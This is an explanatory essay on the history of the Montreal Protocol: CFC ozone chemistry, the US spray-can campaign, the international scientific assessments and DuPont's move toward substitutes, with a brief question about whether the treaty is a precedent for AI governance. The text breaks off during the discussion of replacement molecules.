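# The Montreal Protocol as a mix of expert groundwork and public alarm, and whether AI governance could follow it

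## What the Montreal Protocol did, and the two kinds of politics behind it

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987, and every member state of the United Nations has since joined. Permitted production of CFCs ended in January 2010, apart from a few very small exemptions, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting gases peaked in 1987 and have fallen a long way since.

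The treaty stands out for its timing. The signatories accepted costs to prevent damage that lay mostly in the future. They also signed before scientists had proved what caused the worst damage already visible, the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring that newspapers called the ozone hole. Scientists, diplomats, company managers and a worried public all contributed to the result, though participants and scholars still disagree about how much each mattered.

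### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), from the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, which reviews the science for the treaty's members, reports that all the world's ozone, brought down to the ground, would make a layer only about three millimetres thick. Yet it absorbs all of the Sun's UV-C radiation, the most dangerous band of ultraviolet light, and most of its UV-B. More UV-B at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and harms crops and aquatic life.

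Ultraviolet sunlight constantly makes new ozone. It splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form O₃. Natural reactions also break ozone down, so the total stays roughly steady unless something speeds up the breakdown.

Chemists created CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were flammable or noxious. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the think tank International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), recounts that by the mid-1970s manufacturers used them as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, as propellants in spray cans, as solvents for cleaning electronic parts, and to expand foam. CFCs were not toxic, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything. When the independent scientist James Lovelock detected them in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed, he took them for a harmless tracer.

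Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that the chlorine they release there would destroy ozone. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule, and the atom then goes through two reactions:

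Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, releasing the chlorine to start again. Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The loose atom might otherwise have formed new ozone, so its loss matters too. Chlorine is a catalyst in this cycle because it comes out unchanged.

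A trace of chlorine can do a lot of harm because a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, though published figures differ. A Columbia University lecture slide gives about 10,000, and IISD gives more than 100,000. The Scientific Assessment Panel is less precise and probably safer, giving thousands before the atom reacts with some other gas and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere.

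This cycle does not account for the ozone hole. It runs fastest above about 30 kilometres, where loose oxygen atoms are more plentiful, whereas the Antarctic loss happens lower down. There the winter air gets cold enough, below about −78°C, for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most stratospheric chlorine normally sits in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surfaces of the cloud particles these compounds turn into chlorine monoxide in large amounts. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine monoxide molecules react with one another, light splits the product, and the freed chlorine attacks more ozone:

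ClO + ClO → (ClO)₂

(ClO)₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Together, these reactions turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules without needing free oxygen atoms. They can destroy 2 to 3 per cent of the ozone a day. Nobody understood the clouds' role until after the hole was discovered, so the 1974 theory gave governments reason to expect the ozone layer to thin gradually, but no warning that it could suddenly collapse over Antarctica.

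CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, and both facts shaped the politics. The Scientific Assessment Panel puts the atmospheric lifetime, the time it takes to remove about 63 per cent of a gas, at 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. In 2020, a decade after production had all but ended, the air held only 2.8 per cent less CFC-12 than in 1993. A government that waits for visible damage before it acts will live with that damage for decades. Most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but winds carried the gases through the stratosphere of both hemispheres in comparable amounts, so no country could protect the ozone above it just by cutting its own emissions.

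### The order of events

- June 1974: Molina and Rowland published their paper in the journal *Nature*. It got little publicity until September, when the American Chemical Society heard the hypothesis at its national conference, as the political scientist Peter Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992).
- March 1978: Three US agencies banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in all but "essential" products. The Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal of regulations, dates their action to 17 March.
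- March 1985: Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set up cooperation on research and monitoring but required no cuts.
- May 1985: Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature*.
- December 1986: Negotiators began talks on binding controls. They met for a second round in Vienna in late February 1987.
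- 16 September 1987: Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, with a commitment to bring certain CFCs down to 50 per cent of 1986 levels by 1998, in the summary of EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) (EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency).
- 1987 to 1988: Research flights into the hole and the analysis that followed established chlorine from industrial gases as the main cause. In October 1987, a month after the signing, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told US senators that there was "no longer reason to doubt" it.
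- June 1990: Ninety-three countries, meeting in London, agreed to phase CFCs out altogether.

Popular accounts sometimes get the order of these events wrong. IISD, for instance, lists the American spray-can ban among the measures that countries took after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the ban came in 1978, seven years earlier. This error exaggerates the hole's influence. The discovery was also published two months too late to explain the Vienna Convention, and proof of what caused the hole came too late to explain the signatures of September 1987. The dates alone do not show what moved governments between May 1985 and the signing.

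### Expert-driven and salience-driven governance

Under expert-driven governance, scientists, officials and firms make the rules mainly among themselves, and the public pays little attention. British and American economists worked this way on parts of the economic settlement after the Second World War. But in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) writes that these experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

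Salience is the amount of attention that the public, the press and elected politicians give an issue. Under salience-driven governance, officials make rules because that attention has made inaction politically risky. The American campaign against the spray can is an example. Few people could follow the chemistry, but anyone could decide not to buy a can of deodorant. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), a press release for the first day of the phase-out, reports that releases from aerosols had already dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, and that many producers had switched to other propellants or to pumps. Such a large drop before any federal deadline is consistent with a market responding to public alarm, but the expectation of a ban and the price of the alternatives may also have contributed.

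Real cases mix the two kinds of politics. Molina and Rowland were experts who also sought attention for the issue. Molina later explained that they took it to policymakers and the news media because "this was the only way to ensure that society would take some measures".

Haas's work is the standard account of how experts gain influence. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. For ozone this meant, roughly, people who thought governments had a duty to protect the ozone layer, believed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying it, settled disputes with laboratory results, atmospheric measurements and computer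 models, and wanted emissions to fall. A chemist who measured reaction rates but had no opinion about regulation would not qualify, while a civil servant who had absorbed the science and pushed for controls would. Haas counts policymakers as well as atmospheric scientists in the ozone community.

Such a network gains influence when governments are uncertain. A minister faced with an invisible gas and a threat decades away may not know what the national interest is, and has to ask someone. Whoever answers frames the problem, which partly determines what the minister will want. Members of the network may also take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the original argument. A government they have persuaded can then press other governments.

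*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* applies this account to CFCs. Haas argues that the ozone community affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, whose choices then changed the situation for everyone else. He drew on UNEP and State Department files and on more than thirty-five interviews from 1988 to 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. The interviews were close to the events, but people interviewed soon after a success may overstate their own part in it. A more serious problem is that if the experts succeeded through a very powerful state and a dominant firm, state power and commercial interest also have some claim to the credit. Haas partly concedes this in *Introduction*, where he writes that the international distribution of power strongly conditions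 how far states follow the preferences of expert networks.

### What public attention adds, and what it can spoil

The case for attention rests on who pays and when. The costs of controlling CFCs fell on identifiable firms straight away. The benefits were to be spread thinly over everybody, and many of the people who would have developed skin cancer were children or not yet born. Left alone, a government in that position can put off a decision for years and nobody will punish it. Attention changes the sum, because delay now has a price at the next election or the next hearing. It can also strengthen a negotiator's hand abroad. At a congressional hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whether his bills on the subject had helped in the talks for a strong treaty. Benedick said yes. (He was answering the man who had introduced the bills,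 so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.)

Public attention is also unreliable. It fades, often as soon as a government has done something that looks like a solution, while CFCs stay in the air for half a century or more. A rule that depends on public worry for its enforcement becomes hard to enforce once people worry about something else. Expert bodies and permanent secretariats are duller, but they keep meeting after the public has lost interest.

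Attention can also polarise an issue. Once people split into camps, evidence tends to persuade only those who already agree with it. The ozone debate was somewhat polarised even among specialists. In an April 1988 interview with Haas, a scientist who worked with a non-governmental organisation described the opponents of controls as "Martians", with a different standard of values.

Public attention can also fix on the wrong remedy, or on only part of the right one. Spray cans accounted for over half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and the 1978 ban on CFC propellants removed nearly half of the national total, according to the Federal Register. But refrigerators, foams and solvents released the same chlorine and had none of the spray can's notoriety. *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a report in the trade journal *Chemical and Engineering News*, mentions that EPA was then still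 considering whether refrigerants and other industrial uses needed restrictions. In August 1986 the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Ozone Demise Quickens Despite '78 Ban on Spray Propellant".

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Molina called the protocol a very important precedent for solving global environmental problems. Whether it is also a precedent for governing artificial intelligence depends on what made the treaty possible. If it was patient scientific assessment, then AI needs something comparable, and experts could start building it without waiting for public alarm. If the ozone hole was indispensable, good groundwork on AI could sit unused until some discovery frightens people. If the treaty was possible mainly because CFC producers could expect to sell a substitute, then much depends on whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models,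 have anything similar to gain from limits. Diplomacy may also have been decisive, since somebody had to turn all this into terms that rival governments would sign and later tighten. Judging the precedent therefore requires establishing what each of these factors contributed to the ozone treaty and whether AI has the same ones.

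## The spray-can alarm and the scientific assessments, 1974 to 1987

Americans had argued about the ozone layer before anyone suspected CFCs. In the early 1970s they worried about a planned fleet of supersonic airliners (*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, *Natural Resources Journal*). The engines would have released nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, and chemists including Harold Johnston of Berkeley had worked out that these gases destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle much like chlorine's. Robert Watson, a British chemist who later ran the international ozone assessments, arrived at Berkeley in 1973. He recalled in a 1995 interview, later published in full, that he first saw there what his laboratory work might mean for the public (Grundmann, 2015, *Interview with Robert Watson*). When Molina and Rowland proposed their CFC hypothesis in 1974, a small group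 of scientists already knew how to test it.

### The campaign against the spray can

In 1975 a task force of federal agencies recommended restricting CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences, the private society of scientists that advises the US government, confirmed the danger. Congress held hearings on proposals to ban CFCs from spray cans, and legislators in a dozen states introduced their own bills. Oregon passed a ban, and New York made companies label aerosols that contained CFCs.

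*There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's (1997) study of DuPont's regulatory strategy, describes a contest over regulation that the CFC producers lost. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the uncertainties to be resolved. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

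Consumer-goods companies acted before the research was complete. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference heavily attended by the national media that it would phase out CFC propellants. Other large companies followed, suddenly putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the market moved faster than the political system. The consumer-goods companies had reputations to protect and could use other propellants.

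The federal ban of 1978 completed the phase-out of CFC spray cans that companies had begun. Sweden and a few others aside, the governments of the important CFC-producing countries preferred milder steps. Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* reports that by early 1981 the European producer countries had adopted a partial ban on aerosols, a freeze on production capacity, and a promise to discuss further reductions. Rabin, a Stanford law professor who had just spent a year at EPA, thought this was at least something. But a freeze on capacity still lets a company with idle plant produce more, and European firms went on selling CFCs for spray cans while DuPont and its American rivals lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

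The alarm did not lead to a treaty either. Experts from governments and international bodies met in Washington in March 1977, at the height of public interest. According to UNEP's *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979), they were instructed to review what scientists knew, list the research under way, and agree on who would do what next, but not to consider controls. The meeting drew up the first international plan of action for the ozone layer, and its main product was more research.

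Public and media interest in the United States faded after the ban. Maxwell and Briscoe write that it had sunk so far by 1980 that the industry hardly needed its new lobbying organisation. Rabin, however, remembers CFCs returning to prime news coverage in October 1980, when EPA announced that it was considering further controls. Both can be right, since interest could have been low overall despite a few days of coverage. Shoppers could respond to the 1975 news by not buying spray cans, but there was no similarly simple response to the 1980 news about foam, solvents and air conditioners.

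EPA's calculations showed that a second national campaign could have achieved little. The United States then accounted for about a third of world emissions, and output abroad was growing at perhaps 9 per cent a year. Assuming that emissions reached their expected 1990 level and stayed there, EPA estimated that the world would eventually lose 32 per cent of its ozone if the United States did nothing, and 26 per cent if the United States immediately cut its own emissions by 70 per cent and nobody else acted. EPA therefore proposed only a freeze on American production for the time being, with deep cuts to follow when other producer countries made similar ones. It favoured carrying out the freeze through tradable permits, which would have let companies buy and sell the right to use a fixed total of CFCs.

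### A law that did not require proof

Congress had given EPA strong legal authority. The Clean Air Act Amendments of August 1977 required the agency to propose controls on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. EPA did not need to show that a substance had already affected the stratosphere or caused harm. It also had to consider feasibility and cost, so the standard did not determine how strict the rules should be.

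The industry's main argument was that regulators should wait until instruments detected a real loss of ozone. Rabin objected that emissions might already have passed a tolerable level by the time they did. Under the 1977 standard, regulators could act on a sound forecast instead.

The standard also made the forecasts very important. EPA could act on a reasonable expectation of harm, so anyone who wanted to stop it had to attack that expectation, most obviously with a lower estimate of future ozone loss. New estimates came out regularly because the Act required EPA and other agencies to sponsor research and report to Congress every two years. EPA turned for help to the Academy, which does its advisory work through the National Research Council. The Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) lists six earlier Council reports on threats to the ozone layer since 1975.

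### Why the Academy's estimates kept changing

The figure that everyone quoted was the answer to an artificial question. Suppose that factories released CFCs at the same rate every year until the atmosphere settled into a new balance, which would take more than a century. How much less ozone would there be overhead, as a global average? The Academy's answers went up and then down:

- 1976: 7.5 per cent.
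- 1979: 16.5 per cent. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported this as a doubling of the 1976 figure, and added that a British government report doubted whether such estimates meant much. The margin of error was 11.5 points either way, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 28 per cent.
- 1982: 5 to 9 per cent.
- 1984: 2 to 4 per cent. Maxwell and Briscoe attach this range to the Academy's reports of 1982 and 1983, but Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, attribute it to the report of 1984.

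Nobody had changed their mind about the basic theory. The calculations came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air and work out how gases mix up and down it and react. The modellers took the speed of each reaction from laboratory measurements. The results changed when a new measurement gave a different speed, or when somebody noticed a reaction that the models had left out.

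Much of the movement came from one scrap of a molecule, hydroxyl (OH). Chlorine does no harm to ozone while it sits in hydrogen chloride, and hydroxyl sets it free:

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

The more hydroxyl there is, the more chlorine is loose and the more ozone disappears. In the late 1970s chemists found that a reaction which makes hydroxyl goes much faster than they had thought:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

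That pushed the estimates up. Then other measurements pushed them down. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, lists the changes since 1979. Laboratories had raised the speeds of several reactions that use hydroxyl up, among them:

OH + HNO₃ → H₂O + NO₃

OH + H₂O₂ → H₂O + HO₂

With these reaction rates, the models contained less hydroxyl below about 30 kilometres, so more of the chlorine stayed in compounds that do not destroy ozone, and the predicted ozone loss fell to about 6 per cent. A 1981 industry review in UNEP's archives describes a drop from about 10 per cent to about 6 within a single year.

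The new chemistry was probably better, because it brought the calculated amount of chlorine monoxide in the lower stratosphere closer to balloon measurements. But Cicerone did not treat the lower figure as reassuring. Nearly all the revised reactions were still uncertain, and nobody had yet positively detected some of the important compounds, including chlorine nitrate, in the atmosphere. The estimate could be too high or too low, and he wrote that he would not be surprised if the estimates kept swinging.

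Cicerone also pointed out that the quoted figure hid the part of the theory that had not changed. About 40 kilometres up, the new measurements made little difference, and chlorine was still expected to destroy a lot of ozone. "No serious doubt at all exists on this point," he wrote. All the models in the 1985 assessment supported this, predicting losses of more than half the ozone at that height if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate.

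Most ozone lies lower down, however, where the chemistry was least certain, and some extra ozone might form there as the upper layers thinned. The predicted change in total ozone was therefore the large loss everybody expected higher up, minus a possible gain lower down that was hard to calculate. A modest error in the chemistry of the lower stratosphere could double or halve the predicted net loss. An official who read only that figure would have thought the scientists were guessing, even though they agreed about a good deal.

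### How the lower figures held up regulation

EPA published its proposal in October 1980, when the Academy's latest estimate of ozone loss was 16.5 per cent. At a workshop in Brussels in January 1981, newer reaction speeds suggested a loss nearer 10 per cent, as Rabin noted at the time, and the proposal went no further.

There were other reasons besides the falling estimates, and Watson told Grundmann that they all came together. Ronald Reagan had won the presidency, and some of the people who came in with him cared less about environmental problems. EPA was split, with two senior managers disagreeing sharply about how serious the ozone issue was. CFC emissions had levelled off, which some people took as a sign that the market was full, but the cause turned out to be a recession. The models also predicted the smallest ozone losses yet. Companies saw low estimates and no political will, so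 they stopped looking for substitutes. Watson thought that stopping the search might have lost a decade.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the lower estimates caused. A new administration that disliked regulation might well have dropped EPA's plan even if the Academy had kept its estimate at 16.5 per cent. But the lower estimates gave it a respectable reason to do so. They also made it harder to argue under the 1977 standard that waiting was unreasonable, because each revision since 1979 had made the problem look smaller and the next one might do the same.

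The later figures suggest that the size of the estimated ozone loss mattered less than people supposed. The 1985 assessment raised the estimate again, but only to about 5 to 9 per cent for constant emissions, roughly half or less of the figure that had prompted EPA's proposal in 1980. Yet governments signed a treaty two years later. The outlook for emissions had also changed. World production was growing again by several per cent a year, so emissions were no longer likely to stay constant.

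Estimates of ozone loss depended heavily on growth in CFC use. For the 1985 assessment, modellers compared a stratosphere containing 8 parts per billion of chlorine with one containing 15. Considering chlorine alone, they estimated an ozone loss of 3 to 9 per cent in the first case and 9 to 22 per cent in the second, with the loss at least doubling in every model. Even a government that doubted details of the chemistry could see that growth in CFC use mattered.

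### One assessment in place of six or seven

By 1980 part of the trouble was too much expert advice. Watson counted at least six or seven reviews of the science in about two years, from the European Community, NASA, the Academy, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the British government. The reviews drew on much the same research but used different assumptions and gave different figures, and companies and other readers paid more attention to the differences than to the similarities.

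Governments could choose the review that suited them, or commission another. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) describes the critical review of recent reports that the Commission had asked a Belgian scientist, Guy Brasseur, to carry out. His summary of NASA's work gave a most probable ozone loss of 15 to 18 per cent, with a range from 7.5 to almost 30. This was not improper, but American officials who cited an American report in Brussels would get a European reading of it in reply.

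Watson, by then at NASA, wanted scientists from all the main countries to write a single assessment together. On the first attempt, in 1981, he learned that which organisation ran the assessment affected who could take part. Adrian Tuck, a British scientist and a friend, said he could not join a NASA programme because he worked for the British government. Watson asked whether he could join if WMO ran it. He could, and the report came out as a WMO document produced with NASA.

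Watson widened the sponsorship for the next assessment. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a Senate committee, lists the sponsors as NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US Federal Aviation Administration, WMO, UNEP, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. Work began in 1984. About 150 scientists of various nationalities, under American leadership, spent more than a year producing *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages, plus 86 pages of references.

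The Academy's 1982 report on the chemistry came from a committee of five, all from American institutions. EPA paid for the study, and the committee commissioned papers from six consultants. The committee was competent and the Academy had the draft reviewed independently, but nobody in Paris or London had a particular reason to treat the result as their own.

The sponsors of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* could suggest names but could not decide who wrote or reviewed it. Only scientists reviewed the report. Watson said no agency, including NASA, could censor it, and he thought this freedom from politics was the key to its success.

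The people who worked on the opening chapter, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, in *Introduction and Science Summary* included Mario Molina, whose 1974 paper had started the argument; Harold Schiff, who had chaired the Academy panel that arrived at 16.5 per cent; Brasseur, who had reviewed the American findings for the European Commission; and Tuck. People who had written or criticised the separate national reports were now responsible for one text.

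They also had a method for finding out why their results differed. Ordinarily each group of modellers chose its own reaction speeds and assumptions about future emissions, so a reader could not tell whether two results differed because of the chemistry, the scenario or the model. Johnston and Kaufman's panel wrote standard scenarios and invited modellers to run them with the same reaction speeds and sunlight values, leaving each group to handle the movement of air in its own way. NASA had tried something similar for a workshop of more than sixty scientists in January 1977, with several groups running their models on a standard set of data. The newer exercise had a broader list of scenarios, and its sponsors came from the governments that would have to negotiate.

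Six groups ran the one-dimensional models: the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, Harvard, an American research company, a Belgian institute, the Max Planck Institute in West Germany, and DuPont. For constant emissions at the 1980 rate, they estimated an ozone loss of 5 to 7 per cent, or 6 to 9 per cent in runs where stratospheric temperature could also change. DuPont's result fell within the same range as the others. Producers could still argue about what to do in response, but they could less easily say that the forecasts came only from people who wanted to ban their product.

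The assessment also reported that rising carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide could, in some combinations, offset much of the ozone loss from chlorine. With chlorine at 8 parts per billion, methane and carbon dioxide doubled and nitrous oxide up by a fifth, the results ranged from an ozone loss of about 5 per cent to a tiny gain. Anyone who wanted to wait could cite those results. But several of the models in the same chapter that represented latitude as well as height showed losses well above the global average over temperate and polar regions, which included most of the countries that made CFCs.

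### Why joint authorship mattered to governments

Benedick told the Senate committee that governments which started so far apart could not have reached a settlement until they all accepted the same evidence. Watson said that without an international assessment, the Americans and the others would each have taken their own position on the science and argued forever. He also noticed that once the scientists sat down together, some of their differences "almost seemed to disappear".

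*Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, argues more generally that authoritative assessments constrained the policy debate in a way that separate research results could not. A journal paper reports one group's finding. Its opponents can wait for a contrary paper or point to an existing one, and a minister has no means of choosing between them. When most of the leading researchers in a field sign a single statement of what they know, including the uncertainties, a delegate who rejects it has to explain why his own country's scientists signed it. An assessment can therefore make existing evidence harder to dismiss without adding new measurements.

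Parson calls his chapter on the years from 1976 to 1985 "The Search for Knowledge-Based Resolution", and for most of those years the search made little progress, despite a steady supply of expert assessments. The reviews of 1979 and 1980 were often careful, but they competed with one another, and several came from governments with a known position.

While Watson chaired the assessment, he declined to say in public whether governments should regulate CFCs, because he thought nobody would trust an assessment whose chairman had taken a side. Some people were unhappy with him for this. He did not object to Rowland and others campaigning as individuals. But when Senator Chafee asked for his view directly at a hearing, around the time of the Vienna Convention, he replied that there should be at least a global freeze and, in his opinion, a cut of about 20 per cent.

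Watson and Benedick both had an interest in the success of the process they describe, so evidence from other sources is useful. Maxwell and Briscoe report that when DuPont's scientists reviewed the company's position in June 1986, they used models and assumptions similar to those in the international assessment. They found that growth in CFC production would lead to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, a result the company had not been seeking. But agreement on the science removed only one of the European Community's reasons for refusing strong controls. The Community had helped sponsor the assessment, yet it was still the main opponent of such controls when negotiations opened at the end of the year.

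The scientists' agreement also did not guarantee that they were right. None of the models included the reactions on cloud particles, so they all failed to predict the Antarctic hole. If 150 experts share a gap in their knowledge, their joint report will have the same gap. The case for acting on the assessment in 1986 was that it was the best available forecast and that waiting for a better one was also risky.

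### How large a cut would hold CFCs steady

Scientists could calculate how much the world would have to reduce emissions just to stop CFCs from building up, even while the chemistry was in dispute. They needed only the amount already in the air and the rate at which natural processes remove it.

Take some round numbers for illustration. Suppose that the air holds 15 years' worth of current emissions, and that the gas has an atmospheric lifetime of 100 years. Call current yearly emissions E. In any year, the atmosphere loses about one hundredth of what it contains:

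yearly removal = 15E ÷ 100 = 0.15E

Factories and leaking equipment add E a year while natural processes remove 0.15E, so the stock grows by 0.85E a year. To hold it steady, emissions must equal removals, which means cutting them by 85 per cent, to 0.15E.

A freeze sounds as if it ought to stop the problem from getting worse, but it holds only the yearly addition constant. With emissions frozen at E, the stock keeps growing until removal catches up, which happens when the air holds 100 years' worth of emissions, nearly seven times the starting amount. Along the way the stock after *t* years is:

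stock = 100E − 85E × e^(−t/100)

Under a freeze, the stock grows to about 23E after ten years, roughly 50 per cent above its starting level, and more than triples after fifty. An immediate 50 per cent cut does better, but the stock still eventually rises to 50E, more than three times its starting level. By this arithmetic, the first Montreal controls would have slowed the build-up without ending it.

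The round numbers are reasonable. Johnston and Kaufman's panel estimated that the air in 1980 contained 285 parts per trillion of CFC-12 and 170 of CFC-11, and that emissions that year were 433,000 and 309,000 tonnes. By weight, the air held about 6.1 million tonnes of CFC-12, or 14 years of emissions, and about 4.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, or a little over 13. With the modern lifetimes of 102 and 52 years, holding concentrations at their 1980 level would have required cutting emissions of CFC-12 by about 86 per cent and those of CFC-11 by about 74 per cent. The combined cut, by weight, is roughly 81 per cent.

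EPA officials reached much the same conclusion. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, they were saying publicly in 1986 that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. The exact match with the illustration is partly luck, since a stock of 13 years or a lifetime of 80 would have given a slightly different answer. Emissions would also lag behind any cut in production, because refrigerators and rigid foam hold their CFCs until they leak or somebody scraps them.

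The 85 per cent figure was useful because it did not change every time a laboratory revised a reaction rate. Even an opponent who accepted the Academy's lowest estimate of ozone loss had to admit that chlorine would keep rising under a freeze. But the calculation did not determine what level of chlorine was acceptable. Someone who thought the atmosphere could safely hold twice as much would see no need for such a deep cut straight away, and answering that objection still required the models.

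### Rome, Leesburg and Würzburg

Governments left Vienna in March 1985 without agreeing on any controls. Before formal talks resumed, UNEP held a two-part workshop where government experts could meet without having to bargain. In Rome, in May 1986, participants discussed how much CFC the world produced and used, how demand might grow, and what controls would cost. In Leesburg, Virginia, in September, they compared ways of designing the controls.

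Economic forecasts, the subject of the first meeting, mattered as much as the chemistry. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that the stratosphere has at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light, and that most models included about 150 or fewer of these. It also notes that the results were extremely sensitive to the assumed growth of emissions. In one set of projections, the harm to public health was 90 per cent greater when emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than when they grew by 1.2 per cent. Two delegations that agreed on the chemistry could therefore still differ by a factor of nearly two in the harm they predicted if they expected different growth in demand for products such as air conditioners.

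The Rome meeting did not resolve those disagreements. Producers and governments had different expectations of growth, and some countries had published little about their output. By most accounts, the Leesburg meeting was more productive, partly because participants could discuss possible rules without committing anybody to them. Neither meeting could decide anything, but when the negotiators met again in December, many already knew one another's objections.

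The scientists met separately in April 1987, at Würzburg in West Germany, after two rounds of formal negotiation. UNEP asked them to compare different models' results for the control strategies under discussion. This was a narrower task than the 1985 assessment, whose scenarios had covered typical possibilities, such as emissions growing by 1.5 or 3 per cent a year. The delegates now wanted to know about the specific rules they were negotiating. A plan might, for example, cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12 and let other chlorine compounds grow.

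Running the same proposals through several models let delegates see, as they could not in 1980, how much of the difference in results came from the models and how much from the policies. If a weak plan did badly in all the models, its supporters could no longer defend it by choosing a favourable one. The comparison was useful even without a single correct forecast, which nobody at Würzburg could have supplied while the cause of the Antarctic hole remained in dispute.

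The calculations showed delegates roughly how much ozone a given schedule of cuts would save, but they did not cover what the cuts would require of the people who made and used CFCs. For example, they did not show whether a manufacturer would be able or willing to have another refrigerant ready in five years.

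## Why CFC producers came to accept controls

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it could have substitutes for CFCs on sale in volume in roughly five years if its customers had a reason to buy them. The company had identified several candidates in the 1970s and then stopped working on them. In a position statement signed by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division (Freon was the company's trade name for CFCs), DuPont blamed both the market and regulatory policy for the missing incentive. The economics mostly support this view, though it was also convenient for the company.

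### A large share of a poor business

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Smith (1998) puts its share of sales in 1985 at half the American market and 27 per cent of the world market. No other large producer was strong in the United States, Europe and Japan at once. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies mostly made them near their customers.

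DuPont, the largest producer, did not make large profits from CFCs. Once Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans, the factories could make much more than they could sell. Maxwell and Briscoe found that inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give big customers substantial discounts. Smith reports that the CFC business earned 1.6 per cent of sales after tax from 1974 to 1979 and about 3 per cent in the early 1980s. Production shifted away from the United States, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their spray-can customers.

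CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. In the early 1980s the company cut research and investment in the Freon division to less than a third of its usual level and tried to become the cheapest American producer. According to Smith, DuPont meant to keep making CFCs even if its rivals stopped.

### Why the search for substitutes stopped

Chemists knew where to look for a replacement. CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. If a molecule also contains hydrogen, hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere can break it up, so less of its chlorine reaches the stratosphere. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32:

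CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) → CH₂F₂ (HFC-32)

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) destroy some ozone, though much less than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Dugoua (2023) points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that patents on such molecules go back to the 1930s.

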